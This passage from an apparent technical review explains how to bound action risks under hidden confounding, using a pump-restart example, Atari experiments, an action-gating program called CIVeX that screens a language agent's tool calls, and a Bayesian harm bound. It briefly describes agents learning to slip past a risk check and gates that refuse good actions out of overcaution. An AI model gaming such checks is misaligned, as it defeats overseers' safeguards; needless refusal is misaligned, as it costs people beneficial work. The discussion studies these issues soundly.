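The other test simulates children with autism who speak very little, using a model based on a real trial. Each child is randomly assigned to start with either spoken-language therapy or a speech-generating device. At week 12, clinicians may switch a child from therapy to the device, favouring those they think will benefit, for reasons that nobody records. Namkoong and colleagues compared an adaptive policy, which starts with therapy and adds the device for children who respond slowly, with using the device throughout.

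In one version, the adaptive policy was worse, but the ordinary estimate made it look better. Bounds with Γ = 2, the true value, showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the fitted bound supported this for Γ up to 4.2.

When the simulated data had no confounding, the fitted bound supported the adaptive policy up to Γ = 2.78 and the naive bound up to 1.32. The tipping point was higher with confounded data, probably because the confounding inflated the apparent benefit. A high tipping point is therefore not evidence that confounding is weak.

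#### When the assumption fails

Both simulations satisfy the one-decision assumption by design. It would fail in a real hospital if doctors kept adjusting treatment according to how ill the patient looked, or for the pumps if operators listened to them every day. If an analyst picks the wrong decision, the bound leaves out the actual confounding.

Namkoong and colleagues would like to cover two to five confounded decisions but leave this problem open. The unknown quantities for those decisions multiply together, so a standard search may again miss the true worst case.

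### Assuming the worst at every step

Another approach sets no limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced each choice. It starts from the *Bellman equation*, which breaks a long sequence into single steps. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = average immediate reward + γ × average value of the next state

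Here the value of a state is the Q of its best action. The discount factor γ (unrelated to the γ in Cornfield's formula) is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. If the log is confounded, both averages may be wrong.

Zhang and Bareinboim replaced this with a *causal Bellman equation* for evaluating a given policy, and Li and colleagues extended it to finding the best one. It uses the logged averages only for the share of cases in which the logged action was a. For the rest, it substitutes the worst possible reward and the worst possible next state:

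lowest Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × (average logged reward + γ × average value of the next state) + P(not a | s) × (lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst state)

The values on the right-hand side are also lower bounds, so the analyst applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Each application computes a Manski bound for one step.

A pump scores 1 if it is still running at the end and 0 if it has failed, with no discount. Each day, half the cases match the agent's restart, and 98% of those survive. The other half count as failures. The lowest possible survival rate is therefore 49% after one day and 0.49⁵, or 2.8%, after five, so the five-day risk could be as high as 97%.

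This bound weakens quickly when the logged actions often differ from the agent's. If they match half the time, only 1/32 of the weight is still based entirely on data after five steps. The bound remains informative when the agent mostly takes the same actions as the people in the log.

### The Atari experiments

Li and colleagues built the causal Bellman equation into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q from screen images. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, updates the estimate for every action at each recorded step. It applies the usual update to the action the demonstrator took. For every other action, it uses the lowest possible reward plus the value of the worst next state. It finds that state by sampling states at random and keeping the one with the lowest estimated value, so it may miss the true worst state.

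Li and colleagues tested it on twelve Atari games. As in Pong, they hid parts of the screen from the learner, such as the score, an opponent or a radar map. They trained each learner for a million steps, repeated the training with five random seeds, and scored the learners on the masked games.

| Game | Random play | Demonstrator | Better of the two standard learners | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
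| Pong | −20.7 | 20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 89.0 | −6.9 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 219.2 | 4.9 | 131.2 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,412 | 282 | 980 |
| Gopher | 258 | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Road Runner | 12 | 16,561 | 1,168 | 27,414 |

On the earlier scale, where the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over all twelve games. The standard learners in the table, trained on the same demonstrator's play, averaged about 0.1. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games despite seeing less of the screen. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant details that the masks removed.

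Causal-DQN also learned more cautious strategies. In Gopher, the demonstrator followed the gopher through its tunnels, which the learner could not see. The learner instead waited near the centre and moved only when the gopher dug its way out.

With a stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN reached only 0.55 of that demonstrator's score. In Boxing it scored −16.9, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the arena, which the mask hid from the learner. When Li and colleagues hid the left half instead, the learner matched the demonstrator's score of 100. In Asterix, Causal-DQN scored 586 against the demonstrator's 250,182. Li and colleagues think this is because the demonstrator often chose at random among several good actions, and a learner that always picks a single best action can't represent that.

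These scores are strong evidence that the algorithm learns to play well from masked records, but weaker evidence that it does so by handling confounding correctly. The equation gives low values to actions that the demonstrator rarely took, which pushes the learner toward imitating the demonstrator. A learner that copied the demonstrator's most common action could have shown how much of the gain came from imitation, but the comparison did not include one. The detailed version of the algorithm also replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, so part of the training data was not confounded.

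The scores also measure how well the learner plays, not whether its estimated lower limits are correct. The derivation assumes that the hidden factor is drawn independently at every step. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stays close to where it was a moment ago, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover that game.

### Limiting the confounding at each step

The analyst can get narrower bounds by applying a limit Λ at every decision. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) does this for a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The paper assumes *memoryless* confounders, meaning that the hidden factor at one step doesn't depend on the previous state, the previous action or its own earlier value.

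The recorded states then themselves form a Markov decision process, but confounding biases the transition probabilities estimated from the logs. Λ limits how large this bias can be. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the analyst assumes the worst probabilities within this limit. Because the hidden factor is new at each step, the analyst can find the worst case separately for each state and action, working backwards from the last step.

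Each step has an explicit solution. If e is the nominal propensity of the action, then

worst-case value = w × (ordinary average) + (1 − w) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of results), where w = e + (1 − e)/Λ

For the pumps at Λ = 2, w is 0.75. The failure rate is 2% among all restarted pumps and 6% among the worst third, so the worst-case daily risk is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%, as in the one-day log. Over five days, the upper bound on the risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, compared with 97% when nothing limits the confounding.

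The bound is sharp when there are two actions. With more than two, it remains valid but may be wider than necessary, because the worst cases for different actions may not be able to occur together.

How fast the worst case deteriorates depends on the system. Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyse a simple model in which each state is a multiple of the previous one plus random noise. If the multiple is below 1, disturbances fade and the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. At exactly 1 it grows with the square of the number of steps, and above 1 it can grow exponentially. Λ matters less in this model because the bound grows only with its logarithm. An analyst would therefore gain more from shortening a sequence of actions than from justifying a slightly smaller Λ, at least if a fault tends to get worse.

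Estimating the worst results also gets harder as Λ grows, because they come from a smaller share of the data. In a simulation with 25 recorded features and four steps, the mean squared error of a simple version of the method rose from 0.69 at Λ = 2 to 433 at Λ = 15. With a correction that makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the cut-off for the worst results, the mean squared error at Λ = 15 was only 2.7.

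Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, apply Λ to the probability of each next state instead of to the operators' choices. Any next state can be between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely as in the log. This gives sharp bounds for any number of actions and also covers changes in the environment after the log ended. Their method provides confidence intervals, and some estimation errors widen the bounds without making them invalid.

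The two uses of Λ give different results for the pumps. Doubling the probability of failure raises the daily risk to 4%, while doubling the odds of a restart raises it only to 3%, because half of the outcomes are already known.

### How long the hidden factor lasts

Bennett and colleagues say that all the robust methods they review for confounding at every step, including their own, assume a new hidden factor at each step. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, considers this reasonable for a central bank responding to oil price shocks, since an earthquake at an oil field in one quarter is little help in predicting what happens in the next. He considers it unreasonable for most medical records, because a patient's poverty or undiagnosed chronic illness lasts from one visit to the next. The assumption is also unreasonable when the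 hidden factor is a worn pump bearing, which stays worn from one step to the next.

If the hidden factor does last, a bound that treats it as new each time can be badly wrong. In the example of ten decisions that change nothing, suppose an analyst correctly sets Λ to 1.5 and uses the list of earlier actions as the recorded state. At each of the first nine steps, taking the action leads to the same longer list whatever the hidden factor is, so the method allows for confounding only at the last step. The resulting lower bound on the success rate of always acting is 86%, but the true rate is 50%.

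An analyst can sometimes tell from the log that a hidden factor persists. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that with memoryless confounders, the next recorded state should depend only on the current state and action, which can be tested. In the ten-decision example, someone who has acted nine times in a row will act again with probability 54%, not 50%, which suggests that something persistent influences the choices. Adding the earlier actions to the recorded state is the natural way to make such a test pass, but it produces the false 86%.

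Bruns-Smith measured how much the bounds narrow under the assumption that the hidden factor is new at each step, using four test problems with confounding only in the first decision. In one, the new policy was worth 0.70 without confounding. His lower limit was 0.40, while Namkoong and colleagues' limit, which doesn't rely on the assumption, was 0.03. Part of the gap came from differences in how the two methods measure confounding. When he used the same number for both, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds improved in two problems but remained unusable in the other two. The narrower bounds are better only if the assumption holds, since they leave out the cases that make the other bounds wide.

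Knowledge of how the system works can narrow the bounds further. Bruns-Smith also lets the analyst limit how much the hidden factor changes the odds of each next state. In a grid-navigation problem, setting this limit to 2 let him show that the new policy was better than the old one at every Λ he tried, up to 10. Without that limit, his simpler bound failed to show this once Λ reached 3.

The next table gives the highest risk for a pump that the agent restarts every day. The fourth row gives a simple upper bound, found by multiplying the largest permitted weights for each day, so the true worst case may be lower.

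| Assumption about the hidden factor | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 2% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Λ = 2, and it influences only the first day's choice | 3% | 14.4% | 27% |
| Λ = 2, and it is new each day | 3% | 14.1% | 26% |
| Λ = 2, and it may last and influence every choice | 3% | 37% | over 100% |
| No limit on its strength | 51% | 97% | 99.9% |

The second and third rows are almost equal but depend on different facts. The second would apply to the utility if operators listened to a pump when its controller first faulted and then followed a written schedule. The third would apply if they listened every day to something that changed daily, such as air in the pipes. If they listened every day to the same worn bearing, only the last two rows would apply, and neither would help the utility approve ten days of automatic restarts.

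## Using the bound to act, refuse or experiment

With the same bound on the action risk, the utility might let the agent restart every controller, refuse the restart, or run an experiment first, depending on which mistake it most wants to avoid.

### Three decision rules

The *ceiling rule* allows an action if its worst-case risk, including sampling error, stays below a fixed limit. For the earlier one-day pump log, with no recorded features, the worst-case risk is about 2.9% at a Λ of 1.5. If the utility can justify that Λ, a 3% ceiling allows the restarts. At a Λ of 3, the worst-case risk is about 4.7%, and the utility has to refuse them.

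The *regret rule* selects the option whose largest possible regret, under any permitted confounder, is smaller. An option's regret is the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the better option. At Λ = 5, restarting every controller could be worse than leaving them alone by up to 6% − 4.8%, or 1.2 percentage points. Leaving them alone could be worse than restarting by up to 24% − 1.2%, or 22.8 points, so the utility restarts them.

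Under the *baseline rule*, the agent departs from the baseline only if no permitted confounder would make departing worse than staying with it. The rule allows the restarts up to a Λ of 4, the tipping point for the comparison, or about 3.3 once sampling error is accounted for.

| Λ | Ceiling rule (3%) | Regret rule | Baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Restart (risk at most 2.9%) | Restart | Restart |
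| 3 | Refuse (up to 4.7%) | Restart | Restart |
| 5 | Refuse (up to 7.0%) | Restart (regret of 1.2 points against 22.8) | Leave alone |
| No limit | Refuse (up to 51%) | Restart (47 points against 53) | Leave alone |

Under the regret rule, the agent never refuses to restart here, even with no limit on the confounder, because restarting looks so good in the log. If the operators were listening to the pumps, restarting is the wrong choice, but only by 1.2 points. The rule gives no special protection against breaking pumps, so it suits someone who counts a failure caused by acting the same as one caused by not acting.

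Jin and colleagues show that choosing at random reduces the worst-case regret further. At Λ = 5, the utility would restart a random 95% of the pumps, which caps the regret at 1.14 points whichever option is better. With no limit on Λ, it would restart 53%. Random choice also produces unconfounded records, so the utility would be running an experiment at the same time.

The ceiling rule is weak in a different way, because it doesn't account for the risk of not acting. At Λ = 3 the agent must refuse the restarts because their risk might reach 4.7%, even though leaving the pumps alone carries a risk of at least 5.3%, or 4.9% after allowing for sampling error. A ceiling makes sense when refusal leads to something safer, such as an immediate visit from a technician.

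The utility could also keep the operators, whose risk is 5%. Jin and colleagues extend their method to this three-way choice between acting in every case, acting in none, and letting people keep deciding. For the pumps, the worst-case risk of restarting everything passes 5% at Λ = 4, so the agent would take over if Λ were below 4, and otherwise the operators would stay. If the operators were listening, keeping them leaves the risk at 5% instead of raising it to 6%.

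### What an experiment would cost

If the utility thinks Λ could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, the ceiling rule gives no clear answer and an experiment is worth considering. The utility would restart pumps picked at random from all the proposals, including those the operators would have declined. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 3%, it would need about 1,600 restarts if the true risk is 2% and about 6,800 if it is 2.5%.

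The utility needs a control group to compare restarting with the baseline, but not to check the risk of restarting against the ceiling. If the log is right and the risk is 2% with restarting and 8% at baseline, about 160 pumps in each group would probably confirm that restarting is safer. If the true risks are 6% and 4.8%, the utility would need about 4,400 pumps in each group to show that restarting is worse.

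In that bad case, 1,600 restarts would cause about 19 more failures than leaving the same pumps alone. The utility could stop well before then, because it would expect 12 failures in the first 200 restarts if the risk were 6%, and 4 if it were 2%.

### Learning a rule for each kind of pump

The utility can apply the baseline rule to each group of pumps with similar recorded features. The tipping point in each group is the ratio of that group's two failure rates, as in the whole log.

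| Recorded features | Failed after restart | Failed when left alone | Restarting is no worse up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vibration, serviced | 1.4% | 6.8% | Λ = 5.0 |
| Normal vibration, not serviced | 1.6% | 7.5% | Λ = 4.7 |
| High vibration, serviced | 2.6% | 8.3% | Λ = 3.2 |
| High vibration, not serviced | 3.5% | 8.5% | Λ = 2.5 |

At Λ = 3 the agent would restart the first three groups but not the fourth. At Λ = 4 it would restart only pumps with normal vibration, and above 5 it would restart none.

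With many features, nobody can do this by hand. Kallus and Zhou let a computer search a family of rules, such as small decision trees. For each candidate rule, the computer finds the permitted weights that make the rule look worst compared with the baseline. It then adjusts the rule to improve that worst case, and repeats. They minimise what they call regret, but they measure it against the baseline rather than the best option, so their method is a version of the baseline rule. The baseline is normally one of the candidates and has a regret of exactly zero, so the computer picks another rule only if its estimated worst-case regret is zero or less.

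#### What the guarantee requires

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule satisfies

true regret ≤ estimated worst-case regret + (1/ν) × (B × K + 3) × √(2 log(20/δ) / n)

This version is for two actions and known nominal propensities; estimating the propensities adds an error term. n is the number of cases, B is the largest size an outcome can have, and K grows with the complexity of the family of rules. ν is the smallest true propensity for either action and must be above zero. The proof also requires the true weights to lie within the limits that Λ sets. If the utility chooses too small a Λ, the guarantee fails however large the log is.

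The last term shrinks slowly as n grows. The listening operators restarted one in six of the pumps that a restart would have broken, so ν is 1/6. With 10,000 cases, B = 1 and 95% confidence, the term is more than 62 percentage points even if K is zero. Reducing it to one point would take about 39 million cases. Proofs of this kind use loose constants, and the learned rule may do much better in practice, but the theorem can't certify a rule learned from a log the size of the utility's.

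To help choose Λ, Kallus and Zhou suggest learning a rule at each of several values and then computing its worst case at the others. For the pumps, compare the rules for Λ = 3 and Λ = 4:

| | Worst case if Λ is 3 | Worst case if Λ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for Λ = 3 (three groups) | 86 fewer failures than the baseline | 5 more |
| Rule for Λ = 4 (two groups) | 76 fewer | 31 fewer |

Per 10,000 cases, the more cautious rule gives up 10 guaranteed savings if Λ is 3 and gains 36 if Λ is 4. The utility should probably use the cautious rule unless it is confident that Λ is 3.

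#### The successor method

Jin and colleagues developed a successor to this method that uses the sharp bound and also works with more flexible machine-learning estimates of the propensities, which converge more slowly. They tested it on simulated data with a true Λ of about 4.5. With a method that didn't account for confounding, 95% of people were treated. As the assumed Λ rose, the share of people treated fell much more abruptly under Kallus and Zhou's method than under the new one.

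The baseline version of the new method gave the best average results when the assumed Λ was about 2.7, well below the true value of 4.5. A worst-case rule guards against the most damaging confounder of a given strength, but the actual confounder may do less damage. When the assumed Λ exceeded 4.5, this version became too cautious, and a criterion that compares the worst case of treating with the worst case of not treating did better. For the pumps, that criterion would always choose to restart, since 1% × (1 + Λ) is below 4% × (1 + Λ) for any Λ.

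Jin and colleagues also applied this second criterion to the preschool data. The rule learned by assuming no hidden confounding assigned no children to Head Start, the programme for poor families. The rule learned with Λ at 3.6 assigned a disadvantaged subgroup to Head Start and recommended no preschool for most of the rest. Jin and colleagues regard the second rule as closer to the programme's purpose, which is a reason to find it plausible, but nobody has compared the two rules in a trial.

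### Changing only some of the operators' decisions

The range for a comparison narrows if the new rule mostly agrees with current practice. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) develops this for cases where people see an outcome only if they act. Suppose two policies for choosing which patients to test both skip the same 60% of patients. Nobody knows which of those patients are ill, but both policies score the same on them, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. An analyst who bounds the accuracy of each policy separately, then subtracts, counts that uncertainty twice and gets a range at least 120 percentage points too wide. Bounding the difference directly avoids this, but how much it narrows the range depends on the measure, and it doesn't help for the share of selected patients who turn out to be ill.

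The utility could let the agent restart serviced pumps with normal vibration and leave the rest to operators. This would change the decision for only 750 of the 10,000 pumps, the ones in that group that operators declined to restart. Of these, 51 failed. At Λ = 3, at most 31 would have failed after a restart, so the change would prevent at least 20 failures. Even with no limit on the confounder, the overall failure rate would change by between −0.5 and +7 percentage points, compared with between −4 and +46 if the agent handled every restart.

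Records of past decisions can't by themselves guarantee that a new rule will do better than the operators who made those decisions, unless the analyst assumes a limit on how strong the hidden confounding is. Whenever the rule chooses a different action from the operators, that action might have failed, so the rule can't be guaranteed more successes than the operators achieved. *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) gets around this by adding data from experiments, including experiments that recorded only some of the features.

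Suppose a trial finds that 7.9% of high-vibration pumps fail after a restart, but nobody recorded which ones a technician had serviced. That rate would mean 394 failures among the 5,000 high-vibration pumps in the log. The log records 26 failures among pumps without recent service, so at least 26 of the 394 belong to that group. At most 368 of the 2,500 serviced pumps would therefore fail, or 14.7%, compared with an upper bound of 61% from the log alone.

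In an example that Joshi and colleagues construct, the probability of a good outcome together with a certain combination of features is 0.81. The lower bound from the records alone is only 0.405. Adding a trial that recorded one feature raises the bound to 0.765, and adding a second trial that recorded the other raises it to 0.805.

The gain was smaller on more realistic data from a large trial of aspirin for stroke. Patients were selected to create confounded records, and the information on whether each had been conscious was hidden. The learned rules led to better survival than the simulated current practice, but the extra trials added little to what the records alone achieved. The algorithm also ignores estimation error, and it returns the rule with the best worst case even if that worst case is below current practice. A user who wants a guarantee has to check both points separately.

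### Sorting an agent's tool calls

The methods so far choose a rule in advance. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks each action a language agent proposes, just before the agent carries it out. The program checks whether the available records support the claim that the action will help, while other checks establish that a tool call has the right format and that policy permits it.

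It needs a causal diagram that someone has committed to beforehand, with a double-headed arrow wherever a hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. It then gives one of four verdicts:

- *Execute*, if the diagram allows CIVeX to calculate the effect from the records, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the benefit is at least zero, and the cost is acceptable.
- *Reject*, if CIVeX can calculate the effect but the lower limit or the cost fails the test.
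- *Experiment*, if hidden confounding prevents the calculation but the action is cheap and reversible.
- *Abstain*, if hidden confounding prevents the calculation and the action is expensive or irreversible.

In Rovai's example, an agent wants to add an index to a database table. The diagram contains two recorded confounders, query volume and write volume. After adjusting for them, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 2.85, and lets the agent proceed. If the diagram also had a double-headed arrow between the index and the delay, the verdict would be to experiment.

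In the pump log example, CIVeX's verdict depends on whether the person drawing the diagram knows about the audio line. If they know and draw the arrow, CIVeX can't calculate the effect of a restart, and it abstains because a broken pump can't be undone. If they don't know about it, CIVeX estimates that restarting lowers the failure rate by 6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 5.3, and the verdict is to execute.

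#### The benchmark

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of computer work, such as restarting services and clearing caches. About half of the proposed actions were harmful. Refusing a harmful action earned points equal to the harm avoided, and refusing a good action lost 0.3 times its benefit, so even a program that always abstains gets a positive score.

| | Harmful actions executed | Good actions executed | Average score |
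|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate confounding** | | | |
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 49.7% | 2.90 |
| Gate that follows the logged association | 0% | 49.7% | 2.90 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 29.6% | 2.29 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 20.8% | 2.04 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 1.43 |
| **Strong confounding** | | | |
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 54.5% | 2.76 |
| Gate that follows the logged association | 28.3% | 6.9% | −0.27 |
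| CIVeX | 0% | 39.4% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |

The percentages are shares of all cases. CIVeX never executed a harmful action, while the gate that followed the logged association did so in more than a quarter of cases when confounding was strong. But under strong confounding, CIVeX without experiments did exactly as well as always abstaining, so all of its gain came from the experiments. These were idealised, because the simulator supplied randomised data for the same case and Rovai did not model the cost of collecting it.

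Rovai also gave the diagram and a summary of the records to two language models and asked them to reason step by step. Claude Opus 4.7, since surpassed by newer models, nearly matched CIVeX under moderate confounding. Under strong confounding, it executed no harmful actions but scored only 1.65, because it abstained in many cases where an experiment would have found a benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed harmful actions in 1% of the strongly confounded cases.

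On a standard test that combines real data about infants with simulated outcomes, CIVeX executed 10 harmful actions in 7,470 cases, or 0.13%. But the treatment was harmful in only 487 of those cases, and CIVeX went ahead with it in about 2% of them.

#### What the tests leave out

Rovai proves that, if the diagram is correct, the probability that CIVeX executes a harmful action is at most 5% for each proposal. The diagrams in the benchmark marked the hidden confounders, which largely explains why CIVeX executed no harmful actions there.

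Rovai tested some wrong diagrams by relabelling recorded confounders as hidden. This made CIVeX more cautious, and the share of good actions executed fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. The tests did not include the more dangerous error, a diagram that leaves out a hidden confounder, as with the audio line.

CIVeX was also tested without sensitivity bounds, although the design has a place for them. In that form, it treats any double-headed arrow as a reason to experiment or abstain, however weak the hidden factor might be. A version that used Λ could let the agent restart controllers without an experiment if someone could justify a Λ below about 3.3. It could also report how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to overturn an "execute" verdict, which would give some protection against a wrong diagram.

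### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories about how the world works, instead of one diagram, and gives each theory a *prior* probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns these into *posterior* probabilities, which favour the theories that predicted the data best. Each theory also implies a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

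One way to bound the probability of harm is to use a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic: the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, this theory's prediction is provably at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict exactly the same data.

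Hidden confounding violates the last condition. Suppose the utility considers two theories of the pump log. In the first, operators chose as if by coin toss and the action's risk is 2%, while in the second they chose by listening to the pumps and the risk is 6%. Both theories predict the same log, so more records of that kind cannot change their relative probability, and a utility that starts out 90% sure of the first theory stays 90% sure however many it collects.

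The bound can then be wrong permanently. The method multiplies each theory's probability by the risk under that theory, which gives 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% for the first theory and 0.1 × 6% = 0.6% for the second. It picks the first theory because its product is larger, and reports a bound of 2% even if the second theory is true and the risk is 6%. The method would report 6% only if the utility had given the second theory a prior above 25%. Averaging over the theories doesn't help, since it gives a risk of 2.4%, which is also under the 3% ceiling.

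Bengio and colleagues also bound the risk by the highest risk predicted by any theory that remains reasonably probable. This bound works even if the theories predict the same data. A theory counts as reasonably probable if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at every time. If the true theory's prior is 10%, 95% confidence requires α below 0.5%. The second theory then counts, and the bound is 6%, as it should be.

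This bound holds under hidden confounding, but it depends heavily on the priors. Suppose the utility adds a third theory that also fits the log, in which a restart would have broken every pump the operators left alone. If the theory's prior is 1%, it counts and the bound rises to 51%, the Manski limit, but at 0.1% it doesn't count and the bound stays at 6%. The priors play the same role as Λ in a sensitivity model, and the utility has to justify them in the same way.

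Restarting randomly chosen pumps would distinguish between the theories, because they predict different failure rates for those restarts. If only the first two theories are considered, 6 failures in 100 such restarts would raise the probability of the listening theory from 10% to about 62%.

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options and dies, ending the game, if a reward is too high. With a small α, the bound blocked almost every option, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With a large α, it blocked few options and the agent died often. Even a check that used the true risks allowed many deaths when the ceiling was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk end the game 93% of the time.

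### The cost of refusing a good action

If the log is unconfounded, leaving 10,000 pumps alone instead of restarting them causes 600 extra failures. If the operators were listening, restarting them all causes 120 extra failures. If these are the only two possibilities, restarting gives fewer failures on average unless the utility is more than 83% sure that the operators were listening. A utility that refuses to restart the pumps just because harm is possible may therefore be accepting more failures.

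Protecting against hidden confounding means forgoing some good actions. In the CIVeX benchmark, under moderate confounding, CIVeX refused about 40% of the good actions, while the gate that simply followed the log made no mistakes. In Kallus and Zhou's hormone therapy data, the cautious rule also did worse than the naive one when they made the treatment good for almost everyone.

Mistaken refusals are also hard to notice. A pump that breaks after the agent restarts its controller appears in the log as a failed restart, but a pump that a declined restart would have saved appears as an ordinary breakdown. A utility that reviews only its recorded accidents will tend to tighten the rule over time and never see a reason to loosen it. It could correct for this by carrying out a small random share of the refused restarts, if it can accept the failures that some of them will cause.

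Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an unsolved problem. Some theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, which would give it evidence against such theories.

### Choosing the action with the most flattering bound

An agent usually evaluates many actions. If it computes a bound on the risk of each and takes the action with the lowest bound, that bound is likely to be too low.

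Part of this is sampling error. Suppose there is no confounding, and the log contains 1,000 uses of each of 20 ways to reset a controller, all with a true failure rate of 2%. By chance, the best-looking one will typically show about 12 failures, or 1.2%. The upper 95% limit for that figure is below 2%, so the agent would act on a limit lower than the true risk.

The standard remedy is to make each limit stricter. With 20 candidates, the utility would use a 99.75% limit for each, which keeps the chance of any error among them at 5% or less. If the restart in the pump log were one of them, its tipping point for the 3% ceiling would fall from about 1.6 to 1.35.

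Stricter limits don't correct for differences in confounding. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 4%, and operators took each in half of the cases. They picked the cases for the first action at random, and 4% of those cases failed. They picked the cases for the second skilfully, so only 1% of those failed, although 7% of the others would have. At Λ = 1.5, the upper bound is 5% for the first action and 1.25% for the second. The agent takes the second, whose bound is wrong because its true Λ is far above 1.5. Choosing the lowest bound therefore favours the actions whose recorded failure rates were lowered most by the operators' skill in picking cases, and more data won't change that.

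The statistical guarantees differ in whether they cover all decisions together or each one separately. Kallus and Zhou's theorem covers every rule in the family at once, which is one reason its error term is so large. Bengio and colleagues' second bound also covers all actions together. Rovai's 5% applies to each proposal separately, so if an agent made 1,000 proposals and 990 were harmful, CIVeX could execute about 50 harmful actions and at most 10 good ones without violating its guarantee.

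An agent under pressure to get its proposals approved may also learn what gets past the check. Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem for any risk estimate from a neural network, since the agent may find inputs on which the estimate is wrong. The utility can limit the damage by fixing the list of permitted actions and the value of Λ before the agent sees any bounds. It can then test the agent's chosen action on new, randomly selected pumps, whose results could not have influenced the choice.

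## Comparing the bounds with randomised experiments

The utility can check a bound on the risk of restarting its pumps only by restarting some of them at random. In medicine and software, researchers have sometimes run randomised experiments after observational data had suggested an answer. These cases show whether a sensitivity analysis would have revealed beforehand that hidden confounding could make that answer wrong.

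### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors prescribe hormone replacement therapy for the symptoms of menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because observational studies suggested that the therapy also protected the heart. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) puts the apparent reduction in coronary heart disease at 40–50%.

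Some of the best evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 women in the study between 1976 and 1996. After adjustment for age, the risk of a major coronary event among women taking hormones was 0.54 times the risk among women who had never taken them. The users were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for this and other known risk factors raised the ratio to 0.61, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64.

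The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to combined oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. According to *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), the women on hormones developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. Per 10,000 women per year, the hormone group had 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more breast cancers, but 5 fewer hip fractures.

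The trial's safety board recommended stopping it after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up because the breast cancer results had crossed a preset limit and the overall risks outweighed the benefits. Kallus and Zhou mistakenly attribute the recommendation to heart disease.

#### What an E-value would have shown

A 45% reduction in risk is a risk ratio of 0.55, which has an E-value of about 3.0. The Nurses' Health Study's adjusted ratio of 0.61 has an E-value of 2.7, or 2.2 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. To explain the difference between 0.55 and the trial's 1.29, a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome by risk ratios of about 4.1 each.

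Most readers would probably have called this result robust, since Blum and colleagues found in their review that researchers often dismissed confounding when their E-values were below 2.

A comparison with the recorded features would also have been reassuring. Adjusting for weight, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and family history together changed the nurses' ratio by a factor of 1.13. Unrecorded factors would have had to change it by a further factor of 1.64 to remove the benefit, and 2.1 to produce the harm the trial found.

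A broader definition of harm would have given more warning than the E-value. Among the nurses who took oestrogen with progestin, the risk ratio was 0.64 for heart disease but 1.45 for stroke. For the two combined it was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.11), so there was no clear benefit for confounding to explain away.

#### When the treatment began

The WHI also followed 53,054 women who had made their own decisions about hormones, a third of whom were already taking the combined therapy at the start. Kallus and Zhou apply the 40–50% figure to this group, but Prentice and colleagues apply it to observational research in general. After adjusting for age, they found that the rate ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower in the WHI's observational study than in the trial.

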